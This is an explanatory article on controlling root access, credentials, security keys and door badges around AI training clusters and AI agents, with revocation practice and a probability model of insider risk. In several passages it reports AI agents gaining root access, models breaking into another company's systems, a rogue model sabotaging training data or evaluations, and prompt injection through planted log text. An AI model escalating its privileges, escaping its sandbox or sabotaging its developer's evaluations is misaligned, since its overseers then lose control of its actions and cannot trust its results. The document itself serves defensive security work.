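# Root-access credentials and physical access fobs as a security control for AI systems and their operators

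## Root access, credentials and physical keys around AI systems

Root access is full administrative control of a machine or cluster, including the ability to read, change or delete anything on it. The name comes from "root", the account with full privileges on Linux and related operating systems. Every sizable computer system has an equivalent, because someone has to install software, make repairs and give other people access.

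A trained AI model is unusually easy to steal because it consists of its model weights, a very large set of learned numbers, and anyone who copies them has the model. Root access to the machines that train or run a model is normally enough to copy the weights, alter the model or switch off the safeguards around it. AI companies try to limit this access with credentials (anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password) and with small physical devices that people carry. More recently, they have also had to decide how much access to give AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions on a computer by itself.

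### Who holds access, from training to public service

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for NIST, the US standards agency, divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone contains the machines that train and run models, and the storage zone keeps the data and the saved models. Users and administrators log in through the access zone, which also receives requests from the public. Administrators run everything from the management zone, which contains the identity register and the monitoring systems. The mix of people and programs that can reach the model changes at each stage of its life.

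During training, the weights sit in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. Researchers start the training runs and read the results, while cluster administrators configure the machines. If the developer rents those machines, the cloud company's staff control a layer below that. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described research clusters of this kind, built on Microsoft's Azure cloud and run with Kubernetes, a program that assigns jobs to machines. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in shared data centres, in which customers want their data private, model owners want their weights safe, and the operator has to worry about what code the other two bring in.

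Some programs have access to the training cluster. A build pipeline, for example, automatically tests new infrastructure code and installs it on the machines. OpenAI's pipelines enforced the expected configuration on every change, usually several times a day. The company restricted who could create or trigger them because they can access stored secrets. Anyone who can get a change into such a pipeline can change every machine it configures without logging in to any of them.

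AI agents are the newer case. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported that Anthropic's model Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. In some training, the model also runs code inside the research cluster. After models under test had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced stronger isolation for such workloads and fewer standing privileges, meaning permissions that stay in force when nobody is using them.

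Long training runs periodically save their state as checkpoints so that they can restart after a fault. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out, and existing standards do not sufficiently cover who may open one. Finished versions go into a model registry, a catalogue from which servers fetch weights. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes an attack in which an insider with registry credentials downloads the latest weights directly, bypassing the public interface, where most of the filtering happens. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, co-lead of an industry task force on protecting weights, said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops.

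When a company then offers the model to the public, the model runs on machines that must accept requests from strangers. The company cannot just keep the weights offline because, as OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains, nearly all their usefulness to customers and researchers depends on their being online. Engineers who operate the service can reach the serving machines, and other staff maintain the gateway that filters requests and answers.

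Data-centre technicians can physically touch all of these machines, even if they have no account on any of them. Guo and Tomlinson note that at the scale of a modern AI data centre, hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly. Someone has to go in to replace it, so people are constantly passing the racks.

Access can extend beyond employees and contractors. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-level access to its internal systems to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models for danger. Employee-level access is much less than root access, but each such arrangement adds accounts that someone must issue, monitor and eventually close.

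### What root access allows at each level

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, checks each program's permissions before letting it open a file or inspect another program's memory. Programs running as root "bypass all kernel permission checks", according to the Linux man-pages entry *capabilities(7)*.

A cluster has its own layer of authority. Kubernetes attaches permissions to roles and assigns those roles to people or programs. Its top role is cluster-admin, which Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* defines as super-user access "to perform any action on any resource". Above the cluster there is usually a cloud account used to rent the machines. Every account at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, starts with a root user that has complete access to everything in the account, including billing. AWS advises customers to use the root user only for the few tasks that require it and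 to create a separate administrative user for daily work.

| Control over | Weights | Training runs | Safeguards | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | Read whatever it holds on disk or in memory, which may be only part of a large model | Stop or corrupt the share of the run on that machine | Remove filters and monitors that run there | Edit or delete local records; copies already sent elsewhere survive |
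| A whole cluster | Read the stored secrets that open model storage, or start a program that loads the full model | Stop, alter or replace any run | Change any policy or monitor inside the cluster | Change what the cluster records from now on |
| The cloud account | Copy entire storage volumes, checkpoints and backups included | Delete the machines themselves | Rewrite network rules and everyone's permissions | Switch off the account's logging, unless another account controls it |

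Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory, and is meant to prevent even the machine's administrator from reading the model weights.

The rows of the table overlap more than they appear to. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, permission to start a job in one compartment of a cluster implicitly gives access to the secrets in that compartment and to the powers of any program account there. If the cluster also permits "privileged" jobs, the user can gain access to the underlying machine and may then be able to gain further privileges. One permission that looks read-only (the right to "get" a resource named nodes/proxy) lets its holder run commands in every job on a machine, and those commands bypass the audit log. A company that counts only the people with "administrator" in their role will therefore undercount the people who could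 gain root access.

Attempts to revoke access can leave some of it in place. In Kubernetes, members of the built-in group system:masters bypass all permission checks, so removing their roles does not remove their access. Deleting an account may not be enough either, because an attacker who can create a new user with the deleted user's name inherits any rights the administrators forgot to remove.

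Administrators can also control a server from below the operating system, through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard. It lets them restart and repair the machine remotely, install firmware (the software built into the hardware) and control how the machine starts, whether or not the main operating system is running. Whoever administers the management network can therefore have power equal to root without appearing on any list of root users. Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most serious threats to an AI data centre, partly because malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation.

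### Credentials, and the two questions they answer

Authentication verifies who is making a request, and authorization determines what that person or program may do. In OpenAI's 2024 description, a Microsoft identity service verified logins, while a separate internal service called AccessManager routed requests for particular permissions to the people entitled to approve them.

A thief with a stolen password defeats authentication, and from then on only authorization limits the damage. A dishonest employee passes authentication using their own name and device, so better login devices can't stop them. Least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs, helps against such an employee, as do approval by others and records that the employee cannot erase.

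AI clusters use several kinds of credentials. A password is a secret that a person types. An API key is a long string that a program sends with its requests to a service, and it commonly works until somebody cancels it. An access token also grants access to whoever presents it, but usually for a set scope and time. A copy of any of these works as well as the original, so anyone who finds a key in a shared document or published code can use it.

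SSH, the standard method of logging in to a remote machine and typing commands on it, can use keys so that the user's secret is never sent. The user keeps a private key and the machine holds a matching public key. At login, the user's computer signs a message with the private key, and the machine checks the signature. A certificate adds a third party's confirmation, often with an expiry date, that a public key belongs to a particular name. The weakness is that private keys are often ordinary files, which malicious software on a laptop can copy.

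A system uses a secret signing key to issue tokens. A thief who steals the key can make valid tokens for any identity without logging in, whereas a stolen token gives him only one identity for a limited time. Kubernetes has lesser versions of the same power. Certain users can request new tokens for existing service accounts or approve new certificates, and the project's guidance lists both rights as routes to higher privilege.

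### Login keys and door badges

People use the word "fob" for two devices that have little in common.

A hardware security key is a small device, often the size of a house key, that stores a secret key and uses it to prove its owner's presence when they log in to an account. The owner plugs it in or holds it to a phone, and usually touches it. Some devices also require a PIN, a locally used password (an "activation secret" in NIST's *Glossary*). Codes sent by text message can be intercepted or redirected, whereas a security key authenticates the user and also checks that the service is legitimate, as IT Brief New Zealand explained in reporting that OpenAI uses YubiKeys, a common brand, for its own staff. The secret cannot leave the device, so it cannot be copied the way an ordinary SSH key file can. A security key does not protect the token that the service issues after a successful login.

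An access badge is a card or fob that sends an identifier or a coded reply by radio to a reader at a door, and the door system checks whether that badge may enter. RAND, the American research organisation, lists badges in its checklist for AI developers alongside biometric checks, guards and cameras, with footage and entry records kept for 90 days. It also recommends a second proof of identity at critical doors, because people can clone badges. Some cards both open doors and log people in to computers, but separate systems check the two permissions, so a person who has lost one may well keep the other.

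An AI cluster needs both root-access credentials and physical access fobs because each controls a route that the other doesn't. Fobs don't control an administrator's login from home, and root credentials don't stop a technician at the rack from pulling out a drive or attaching equipment to a machine. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists damaged network equipment, stolen intellectual property and sabotaged hardware or software among the possible results of physical access. It also cites a survey in which 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40% in 2024, though the survey measured concern rather than break-ins.

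The size of model weights protects them better against theft over a network than against theft by someone in the building. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that weights are unusually defensible because they run to terabytes, which is too much to memorise and hard to send over a network unnoticed. But a drive that fits in a coat pocket can hold a few terabytes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), a study of how a hacker might smuggle weights out through a model's own answers, assumes that the attacker is not physically present, because someone in the building with the same access could use a USB drive. RAND's list of controls for model weights accordingly includes badges, guards and surveillance as well as encryption and limits on who may log in.

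An AI agent cannot touch a security key or carry a badge, so it uses tokens and keys stored in software, which are the easiest kinds to copy. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is an early attempt to work out how organisations should identify agents and limit what they may do.

### Theft, sabotage and misuse

Theft means copying the weights or the methods behind them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards or the legal and commercial pressures that restrain its developer. Thiergart argued that methods are harder to protect than weights because a valuable one may be a couple of lines of code. Controls that rely on the large file size of the weights don't protect methods.

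Sabotage damages a model, or the work around it, without removing the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes how a rogue person or model could poison training data or corrupt the tests a company uses to judge its next model. Operators would notice a deleted cluster, but they might mistake a slightly worse training run for bad luck.

Insider misuse means using legitimate access for a purpose the company never approved. Transformer gives the example of "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual refusals. Researchers use them for testing, but a malicious employee could use one for a cyberattack. Misuse overlaps with theft and sabotage, which insiders also commit. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden tampering with models, notes that insiders can steal or sabotage without the elaborate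 intrusion an outsider needs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that some outsiders become insiders by getting hired, such as North Korean operatives working under stolen identities.

Whether an AI model can be an "insider" depends partly on the definition. US government policy counts harm done "wittingly or unwittingly" through authorized access. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that a model with such access meets this test, whatever one thinks about its intentions. They also call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. That seems too strong when physical keys are involved, because an agent cannot walk out with a drive and a prison sentence does not deter it. But they are right that rules written for "personnel" may not cover a program with the same permissions.

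Measuring how much any control reduces these harms is difficult. The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That could reflect good security, or thefts that nobody noticed or admitted. The case for a given control therefore has to rest on less direct evidence. A mechanism's design shows what it rules out when everyone installs it correctly. Probability and expert judgement, such as that of the 21 specialists the IAPS report drew on, can address attacks that have not happened yet, but the results depend on the assumptions used. Field trials and laboratory attacks test real keys and badges, but mostly in settings other than AI clusters. Counts of leaked credentials show how often secrets leak, but not how often somebody uses them. Incident reports describe actual failures, but only those that someone detected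 and chose to publish. Company statements and legal rules record what firms promise or must do, but they leave some details out on purpose. OpenAI's 2024 account, for example, withheld the details of how the company detects intruders.

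## How privileged access is issued, approved and withdrawn

When an engineer needs root on a training machine, one system usually confirms her identity, another collects a colleague's approval, and a third issues a credential that the machine accepts for a limited time. Each system follows a specification or a well-known design, so a reader can work out what it guarantees when installed correctly. The weaker points are often where the systems connect, for example where a strong login produces an ordinary token that anyone can copy.

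### Logging in with a hardware security key

Most hardware security keys follow FIDO2, a pair of open standards. One covers communication between the browser and the key, and the other, WebAuthn, covers communication between the website and the browser. W3C, the web's main standards body, released the current version of WebAuthn, *Web Authentication* (2026), in August. FIDO2 uses a private and a public key much as SSH does.

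The engineer first enrols her security key with the service. She signs in by an existing method, and the page requests a new credential through the browser. The security key generates a key pair for that service alone, keeps the private key and returns the public key, which the server stores with her account. The server can also request a signed statement of the device's make and model, so a company can refuse any device it has not approved. Some employers do the enrolment themselves. In one of W3C's examples, the company mails out a security key with a credential already on it and sends a temporary PIN in a separate message, so that someone who steals the parcel cannot use the key without the PIN.

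Each service gets its own key pair and stores only the public key, so a thief who copies its database can't use the keys to log in anywhere. Each pair is tied to a domain name, such as example.com, and also works on its subdomains, such as login.example.com. The 2026 version of WebAuthn loosens this rule slightly by letting one credential cover at least five related domains, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*.

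A login then goes as follows.

1. The server sends a challenge, a random value that should be at least 16 bytes long and that the server will accept only for this login.
2. The browser passes the request to the security key, along with the domain name whose credential the page wants. If the page's own address does not fit that domain, the browser refuses.
3. The security key finds the key pair for that domain and waits for the engineer to touch it. The server can also require a PIN or a fingerprint, which the device checks itself.
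4. The security key signs a message. The signature covers the domain, a record of the touch and the PIN check, and a digest of the challenge and the page's full address.
5. The server checks the signature against the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it sent and that the address is its own.

The touch shows that somebody is at the device, which stops a remote intruder from using it unnoticed. A device that needs only a touch works for anyone who picks it up, so companies also require a password or the device's PIN. Even a PIN does not quite identify a person. Several people can know the same PIN or enrol their fingerprints on one device, as W3C points out, and the server would treat them all as one user.

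The signed address protects against fake sites. Suppose an attacker lures the engineer to a copy of the login page at a slightly misspelled address, while he opens the real page and passes its challenge on to her. This attack works against a code sent by text message, because she types the code into the fake page and he then enters it on the real one. It fails against a security key because the browser will not let the fake page request the real site's credential, and the key holds no credential for the fake address. If a faulty key signed anyway, the signature would cover the wrong address and the real server would reject it. The engineer does not need to notice the misspelling. A later section covers field trials of how well this works.

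The guarantee fails, though, if the attacker can run code on the genuine site. According to W3C, malicious code at any address that a credential covers can undo all of WebAuthn's protections, so a forgotten test server at old.example.com may matter as much as the login page. An attacker who controls the connection during enrolment can also register his own key in place of the engineer's. He then has to intercept every later login, because her real key will fail whenever he doesn't, and that failure may reveal the attack.

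The design also assumes that the security key is close to the computer. If the key connects by USB or short-range radio, an attacker must be nearby or control the computer. If software can reach the signing device remotely, as with some phone-based approvals, a distant attacker can start a login and try to trick the user into approving it.

After a successful login, the server usually sets a cookie, as it would after any other kind of login. The browser sends this piece of text back with each later request so that the user does not have to log in again for every page. An ordinary cookie has none of the protections above. If malicious software copies it from the engineer's laptop, a thief can load it into another browser and continue her session without another touch, because she has already logged in.

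One way to narrow this gap is an emerging technique called device-bound session credentials, which Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) describe in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft for US agencies and their cloud suppliers. The laptop's security chip holds a private key for the session, and the browser has to keep proving that it can use that key, so a copied cookie stops working on another machine. Malware that stays on the engineer's own laptop could still act through her open session.

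### Lost keys and account recovery

If a private key cannot leave its device, losing the device means losing the key. WebAuthn has no procedure for backing up such a key. W3C instead advises services to allow and encourage people to enrol several devices. An engineer might carry one security key and keep another in a safe. The spare opens the same accounts, so it needs the same care, and people are slower to notice that it is missing because they rarely use it.

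If an operator loses a hardware key, an administrator deletes the matching public key from her account. The lost device still contains the private key, but the server can no longer verify its signatures. If the whole company uses one central login service, a single deletion is enough. Any service with its own login needs a separate deletion, which is easy to forget.

Phones and password managers offer a more convenient option, the synced passkey, which is a WebAuthn credential that software copies between a person's devices. This is probably the right choice for consumers, but it is more doubtful for someone with root access to model weights, because an attacker who takes over the syncing account may get the credential too. WebAuthn gives each credential a permanent flag showing whether software may copy it, so a company can reject copyable credentials for its administrators and accept them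 for everyone else.

Some staff will eventually lose both their keys, and the company will need another way to restore their access. If the help desk will enrol a new key for a caller who gives the right date of birth, an attacker can get in the same way without breaking the cryptography. An account is only about as secure as its weakest recovery method. For privileged accounts, a company can require staff to collect a new key in person, or require a manager who knows them to confirm the request and a second administrator to approve it. These checks may lock an engineer out for a day while a cluster is failing.

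Some login pages respond differently to usernames with and without an enrolled security key, and W3C warns that attackers can use the difference to target the weaker accounts. If an organisation enrols most of its administrators but not all, the rest are therefore easier to pick out.

### A request for root on a training node

Verifying who is asking for root does not settle whether that person should have it. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) argued that AI developers need "two-party control" over every system they use to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Under this design, nobody has persistent access to critical production systems. Anyone who needs access must ask a coworker for it and give a business reason, and the access lasts for a limited time. Anthropic said that major technology companies already used this control widely against both advanced attackers and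 insiders.

Anthropic's fuller name for this was multi-party authorization, a rule that at least two people must approve a sensitive action. Just-in-time access means granting access on request, for a stated purpose and a short time. The two usually go together, but a company can have either without the other. For example, software can grant temporary access with no human approver, or two people can approve access that then lasts for years. Anthropic was still putting its controls in place in 2023, so the post is evidence of what it intended, not of what it had finished. The post also gives the principle without explaining how to carry it out, and common practice elsewhere fills in most of that detail.

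Suppose a training run has stalled overnight, and an engineer suspects a faulty network driver on one machine, or node, in the cluster. She has an account on the company's systems but no root access. She opens an internal access service and logs in with her security key. The service may also check that she is using a company laptop with current updates. These checks give good assurance that the holder of her key is present, but less assurance that the laptop is free of malware.

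She then enters the name of the node, the level of access, how long she needs it and why, usually with a link to the fault report. Software can check some of this, such as whether she is on call and whether the node has reported a fault, but not whether she is honest. The written reason is still useful because an investigator can later compare it with what she did.

The service then sends the request to a colleague for approval. It must not let the engineer approve her own request, and the colleague should log in with a separate security key. The approval must also apply only to that exact request. Otherwise the engineer could get approval for an hour on one node and then change the request to a week on all of them. These conditions stop one stolen account or one dishonest engineer from getting root by this route, but they don't stop two people working together, or one person whose colleagues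 approve everything she sends. The next section covers how much protection a second approver adds when approvers make the same mistakes.

An administrator who can edit the access service's rules or its list of approvers could give himself root without asking anybody, so those edits also need two people. Changes to the build pipeline do too, because approval at the login prompt achieves little if one person can alter what the machines install. Anthropic's post paired two-party control with two existing standards for secure software development, which together give each deployed system a "chain of custody" back to the company that built it.

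Once the colleague approves, the engineer's laptop creates a new SSH key pair and sends the public key to an internal certificate authority, the server that signs the company's certificates. The authority returns a certificate with her name, the account she may use (root) and the period for which it is valid, perhaps one hour. When she connects, the node checks the signature against the authority's public key, which it already holds, and checks that the current time falls within the valid period. The node therefore needs no list of users, and nobody has to remember to remove her from one.

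The certificate's short life limits what a thief can do with a stolen copy of it and its private key. A company can reduce the risk further by keeping the private key on the operator's hardware security key, which SSH software supports. SSH normally checks the certificate only at the start of a connection, so a session opened at 02:50 can continue after the certificate expires at 03:00 unless another system closes it.

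Many companies route such connections through a gateway that records what she types and what the node sends back. She could use root to stop a recorder running on the node, but she has no special privileges on the gateway or on the storage where it sends its recordings. Even a complete recording might show only that she ran a script called fix.sh, not what the script did. Recording cannot stop a theft in progress unless a person or program is monitoring the session, but it does give a dishonest engineer reason to expect that investigators will trace the theft to her.

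When an operator's one-hour certificate for root access expires, she can no longer use it to open a new session, but the changes she made as root remain. She could have created another account, added a permanent SSH key or left a program running that connects back to her. Expiry therefore stops the certificate from working but does not guarantee that her access has ended. For the most sensitive machines, it is safer to erase the node and reinstall it from a known copy after anyone has used root on it, although this will not remove malicious firmware.

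Companies also need an emergency override, which engineers often call "break-glass" access. If the login service fails, nobody can log in to repair it, and if a fire cuts off the office, there may be no approver to ask. Companies typically keep a few powerful credentials outside the normal system, for example a password and a hardware security key in a sealed envelope in a safe. These credentials are a form of standing access, and they have to work when most of the other controls do not. The main safeguard is that using one sets off an alarm and leads to a review, after which somebody replaces the credential. This offers little protection if people use the override every week, because no one will investigate the alarm.

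According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the agency's identity specialists, just-in-time access and minimal standing privilege are not yet in general use, though it is hard to say how many organisations have adopted them. Simpler forms of approval are common, and people can mistake them for these controls. *AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Finnish prototype for sharing AI tools between companies and universities, with roles for each user, an approval step for new users and a log of what administrators do. Approving new users is useful, but it does not require a second person to approve each use of a dangerous permission.

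### Credentials for programs and AI agents

A training cluster runs many programs, and they cannot touch a security key to log in as a person can. The oldest solution is to put a password or API key in each program's settings file. According to NIST, API keys tend to give access to a whole service rather than only the part a program needs, and people often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs.

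A secrets vault is a server that keeps these passwords and keys in one place. A program requests a secret when it needs one, and the vault records the request. Administrators can replace a secret centrally, and some vaults create a new database password for each run and delete it afterwards. *AI4EOSC* (Heredia, López García and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement on a European research platform, where users manage their API keys and storage connections through a common dashboard. But a program needs a credential to open the vault, so a vault alone still leaves a credential to protect outside it.

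Workload identity supplies that first credential. A workload is any running program or job. The platform that starts it records what it started and where, and can use that record to prove the workload's identity. The best-known open standard is SPIFFE, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A SPIRE process on each machine first proves the machine's identity to a central server. When a program requests an identity, the process looks up facts about it in the operating system, such as which account it runs under and which software package it came from. If these match an entry that administrators have registered, the program receives a certificate or token without anyone having to store a secret in a file. These credentials are typically short-lived, and SPIRE renews them automatically.

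Workload identity offers little protection against anyone with root on the machine, including its administrator. Someone with root can read a program's private key out of memory, or start a new process that fits the registered description. Workload identity does limit an intruder to the identities of the programs on machines they control, which is much better than one key shared across the cluster.

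A program that has proved its identity still needs permission to act. Suppose the engineer asks an AI agent to find out why the training run stalled. The platform starts the agent with its own identity, and an authorization server exchanges that identity for an access token that lets the agent read only that run's logs. The usual standard for such exchanges is OAuth, which many websites use to let one service act for a user on another. The token lists its issuer, the agent, the service that should accept it (the "audience") and its expiry time. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that tokens expire within an hour, and say that services must reject any token with the wrong audience. If the agent leaks this token, a thief can use it to read that run's logs until it expires.

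A standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) requires the agent to sign each request with a private key as well as present its token, so a token copied from a log file is useless on its own. DPoP works like the device-bound cookie and has the same limit, because a thief who controls the agent's process has both the token and the key.

Agents are harder to restrict than ordinary programs because nobody knows in advance exactly what they will do. A backup program reads the same folders every night, but an agent diagnosing a fault may need the network settings, then the driver's source code, then something its owner never thought of. In its February concept paper, NIST asked how to apply least privilege when an agent's actions are "not fully predictable" at the start. It also asked what happens when an agent combines data from several sources. A user might be entitled to see each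 item but not the conclusion the agent draws from all of them.

NIST describes a common practice in which people give agents their own passwords or run them on a laptop under the user's own account. The agent then has all of the user's permissions, and the logs record its actions as the user's, though the user didn't take them and may not have understood them. Giving an agent such broad access is also more dangerous than giving it to a person. NIST warns that agents may delete whole datasets by accident, and that even a tightly limited agent may exploit a flaw or use a forgotten credential to gain more access. OpenAI's agents gained root access in a 2026 incident, which is covered in its own section below.

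A better arrangement gives the agent a separate identity and links it to the person it works for, so that the logs record both. If our agent concludes that the node needs a restart, it cannot use its log-reading token to do it, so it sends a request to the access service. The engineer sees the proposed action and touches her security key, and the service issues a second token for that restart alone, without the agent ever holding her credential. Draft standards extend this to chains of agents. One of them, Transaction Tokens, is meant to reduce authority each time one agent hands work to another, so that a helper cannot end up with more authority than the agent that called it.

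People who are asked for approval too often stop reading the requests. Attackers exploit this with ordinary logins by sending a victim repeated approval prompts until the victim accepts. An agent that asks permission every minute has much the same effect without any attacker, and NIST thinks that relying heavily on such approvals carries a severe risk of what it calls consent fatigue. One response is to have a person approve a plan at the start and interrupt them only when the agent departs from it. That seems sensible for routine work, but it depends heavily on software to judge correctly what counts as a departure.

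Scoped tokens also don't prevent an agent from making bad decisions within their scope. Someone could plant text in a log file telling the agent to send the file elsewhere, an attack called prompt injection. The token limits the damage, but whether the agent follows the planted instruction depends on the model and the other software around it.

Standards for agent identity and authorization are unfinished. The concept paper proposed building on existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM, which is used to create and remove accounts across many systems at once. It covered agents inside an organisation but not those from untrusted outsiders. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November conference session (Galluzzo, 2026). *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's NCCoE, offers a summary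 of the comments and a collection of online resources, but the centre has yet to publish the draft project description that would precede any demonstration. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind FIDO2, is looking at agent credentials that would be bound to a human user, work that NIST describes as in its early phases. For now, a company that runs agents on its training cluster has to assemble its own access system from parts designed for more predictable programs.

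### Withdrawing access

Administrators withdraw access when someone leaves, changes jobs, loses a device or comes under suspicion. How quickly it stops depends on the credential.

| Credential | What administrators do | What may go on working |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security key | Delete its public key from the account | Sessions that are already open |
| API key | Delete it at the service that issued it | Accounts or tokens that someone created with it |
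| Session recorded on a central server | Mark the session as ended | Any service that does not check with that server |
| Signed access token | Refuse to renew it and let it expire | The token itself, until it expires |
| SSH certificate | Let it expire, or send every machine a list of cancelled certificates | Open sessions, and machines that missed the list |

Signed tokens are the hardest to cancel because a service can check one without contacting anyone, using only its signature and expiry time. This is fast and works across thousands of machines, which makes signed tokens popular, but a service will keep accepting a token that an administrator has cancelled until it expires. Alternatively, every service can check with a central server whether each session is still valid, which makes cancellation immediate. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that people generally consider this design more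 secure, although it has a reputation for poor performance in large systems and rarely works between separate organisations.

The usual compromise is to issue a short-lived access token, which opens the service, and a longer-lived refresh token, which the holder uses to get new access tokens from the issuer. The issuer cuts someone off by rejecting the refresh token, but an access token already issued works until it expires. If an engineer gets a one-hour access token at 14:00 and the company dismisses her at 14:05, she keeps access until 15:00. That delay may be tolerable for email, but it is long for someone who can read model weights. Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest single-use tokens for high-risk applications.

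One login can also produce many access tokens for different services. Galluzzo and Regenscheid say that cutting off all of a user's tokens at once in such systems is extremely complicated and perhaps technically impossible. Two draft internet standards would help, but only at services that adopt them. One publishes the status of tokens in a list, and the other lets one system send another a command to end a user's sessions.

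A departing root user may have seen passwords and API keys that belong to programs. Closing her account does not disable them, so the company has to replace every one she could have read. A company whose programs use short-lived identities has far fewer to replace.

### When a thief has the signing key

All of this assumes that the company's own issuer created the tokens in circulation. If a thief has stolen the signing key, he can forge a new token after administrators cancel every one they know about. Resetting the engineer's password won't stop him, and neither will her hardware security key, because a forged token lets him skip the login.

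Attackers have used forged credentials to break into systems outside AI. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020, intruders forged signed statements of identity to bypass their targets' extra login checks. In a later case, thieves had a signing key from a cloud vendor's commercial service. The key should not have worked on government accounts, but a checking error led government email systems to accept it, and one agency alone lost over 60,000 emails, according to Galluzzo and Regenscheid. Galluzzo said in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that a stolen signing key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with because the forged tokens look legitimate.

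The remedy for forged tokens is to stop trusting the key that signed them. Services check signatures against a published list of the issuer's public keys. Administrators generate a new signing key, remove the old public key from the list and destroy every copy of the old private key, including backups. Forged tokens then fail, but so do genuine tokens signed with the same key, so every person and program has to authenticate again. This could be expensive during a training run, and a company might hesitate to do it on suspicion alone. Services that store their own copy of the list will continue to accept forgeries until they update it.

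Companies can limit the damage from a stolen key by rotating keys, which means replacing them on a schedule. In a planned rotation, services accept both the old and the new key for a while so that nothing breaks. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend replacing a key at least every 30 days if a cloud company uses it across many customers, every three months if it serves one customer, and every year if it is for a system on the organisation's own premises. Even the shortest period is 720 times the one-hour limit for a token. Companies therefore still need to protect the key itself, and rotation achieves nothing if the intruder still has access and can take the new key.

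The main protection is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds the signing key and signs with it internally. It does for a server roughly what a hardware security key does for a person. The NIST draft would require one for the most sensitive US government systems, allow security chips or confidential computing for the middle tier, and permit keys in ordinary software only for the lowest. These rules were not written for AI companies, but the same reasoning applies to them. Although a module stops a thief from taking the key, someone with root access to the server that sends it legitimate signing requests may be able to send false requests too.

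Certificate authorities have the same weakness, because anyone who steals the key that signs SSH certificates can issue themselves a root certificate for any node that accepts those certificates, without a request, a stated reason or an approver. If the thief has to connect through the gateway, it might still record the session. To shut the thief out, administrators have to replace the trusted public key on every node.

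Two other measures would catch some forgeries. A service can fetch each token directly from the issuer instead of accepting it from the user, which exposes any token that the issuer never made. A service can also require, in addition to the central login, a hardware security key enrolled directly with that service, so a thief with the signing key would still need the engineer's device. Galluzzo and Regenscheid expect few systems to do this because it is inconvenient for users, but they keep it as an option for resources at particular risk. Root access to a machine that holds model weights looks like a good candidate because few people should need it, and they should need it infrequently.

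## How many people should hold root access

An attacker can bribe, threaten, deceive or rob anyone who has root access. A holder might also misuse the access on their own. Each extra holder therefore adds some risk, even if they are as trustworthy as the others. A simple probability model shows roughly how fast that risk grows and how much requiring a second approver reduces it.

### The arithmetic of adding people

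Suppose a company has n root holders, and each has the same probability p of a compromise in a given year. A compromise here means that an attacker gains control of her access or that she abuses it herself. Suppose too that compromises are independent, so that one does not make another more likely. Each holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

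1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If any two holders must act together, a single compromise is not enough, so the formula also has to subtract the chance of exactly one. Any of the n holders could be that one, which gives

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The same method works for three or more people. With p at 1% a year, the results are as follows.

| Root holders | Any one can act alone | Any two must act together | Any three must act together |
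|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% | 7.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

Requiring two people to act together is riskier with 100 holders (26%) than letting any one of 20 holders act alone (18%). A company that adds a second approver but lets the list of holders grow can therefore end up worse off. When n × p is small, the risk is roughly np if one person can act alone and (np)²/2 if two must act together. Halving the list then halves the risk in the first case and cuts it to about a quarter in the second.

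The 1% figure is only an illustration. If the rate is 0.1% per holder per year, the risk with 100 holders falls to 9.5% when one can act alone and about 0.5% when two must act together. The right value depends on the staff, the attackers and what the weights are worth, and companies can't easily measure it because compromises are rare and some go unnoticed.

Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), argued in an interview that no chief executive has 50 employees she can trust with 98% confidence not to steal the weights (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Even if she did, giving all 50 full access would leave almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. To reduce that chance to 1%, she would need to be 99.98% sure of each employee. Nobody knows 50 colleagues that well, so better vetting alone can't solve the problem.

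### When compromises come together

Independence is the weakest assumption in the model, and it matters most when the company relies on a two-person rule.

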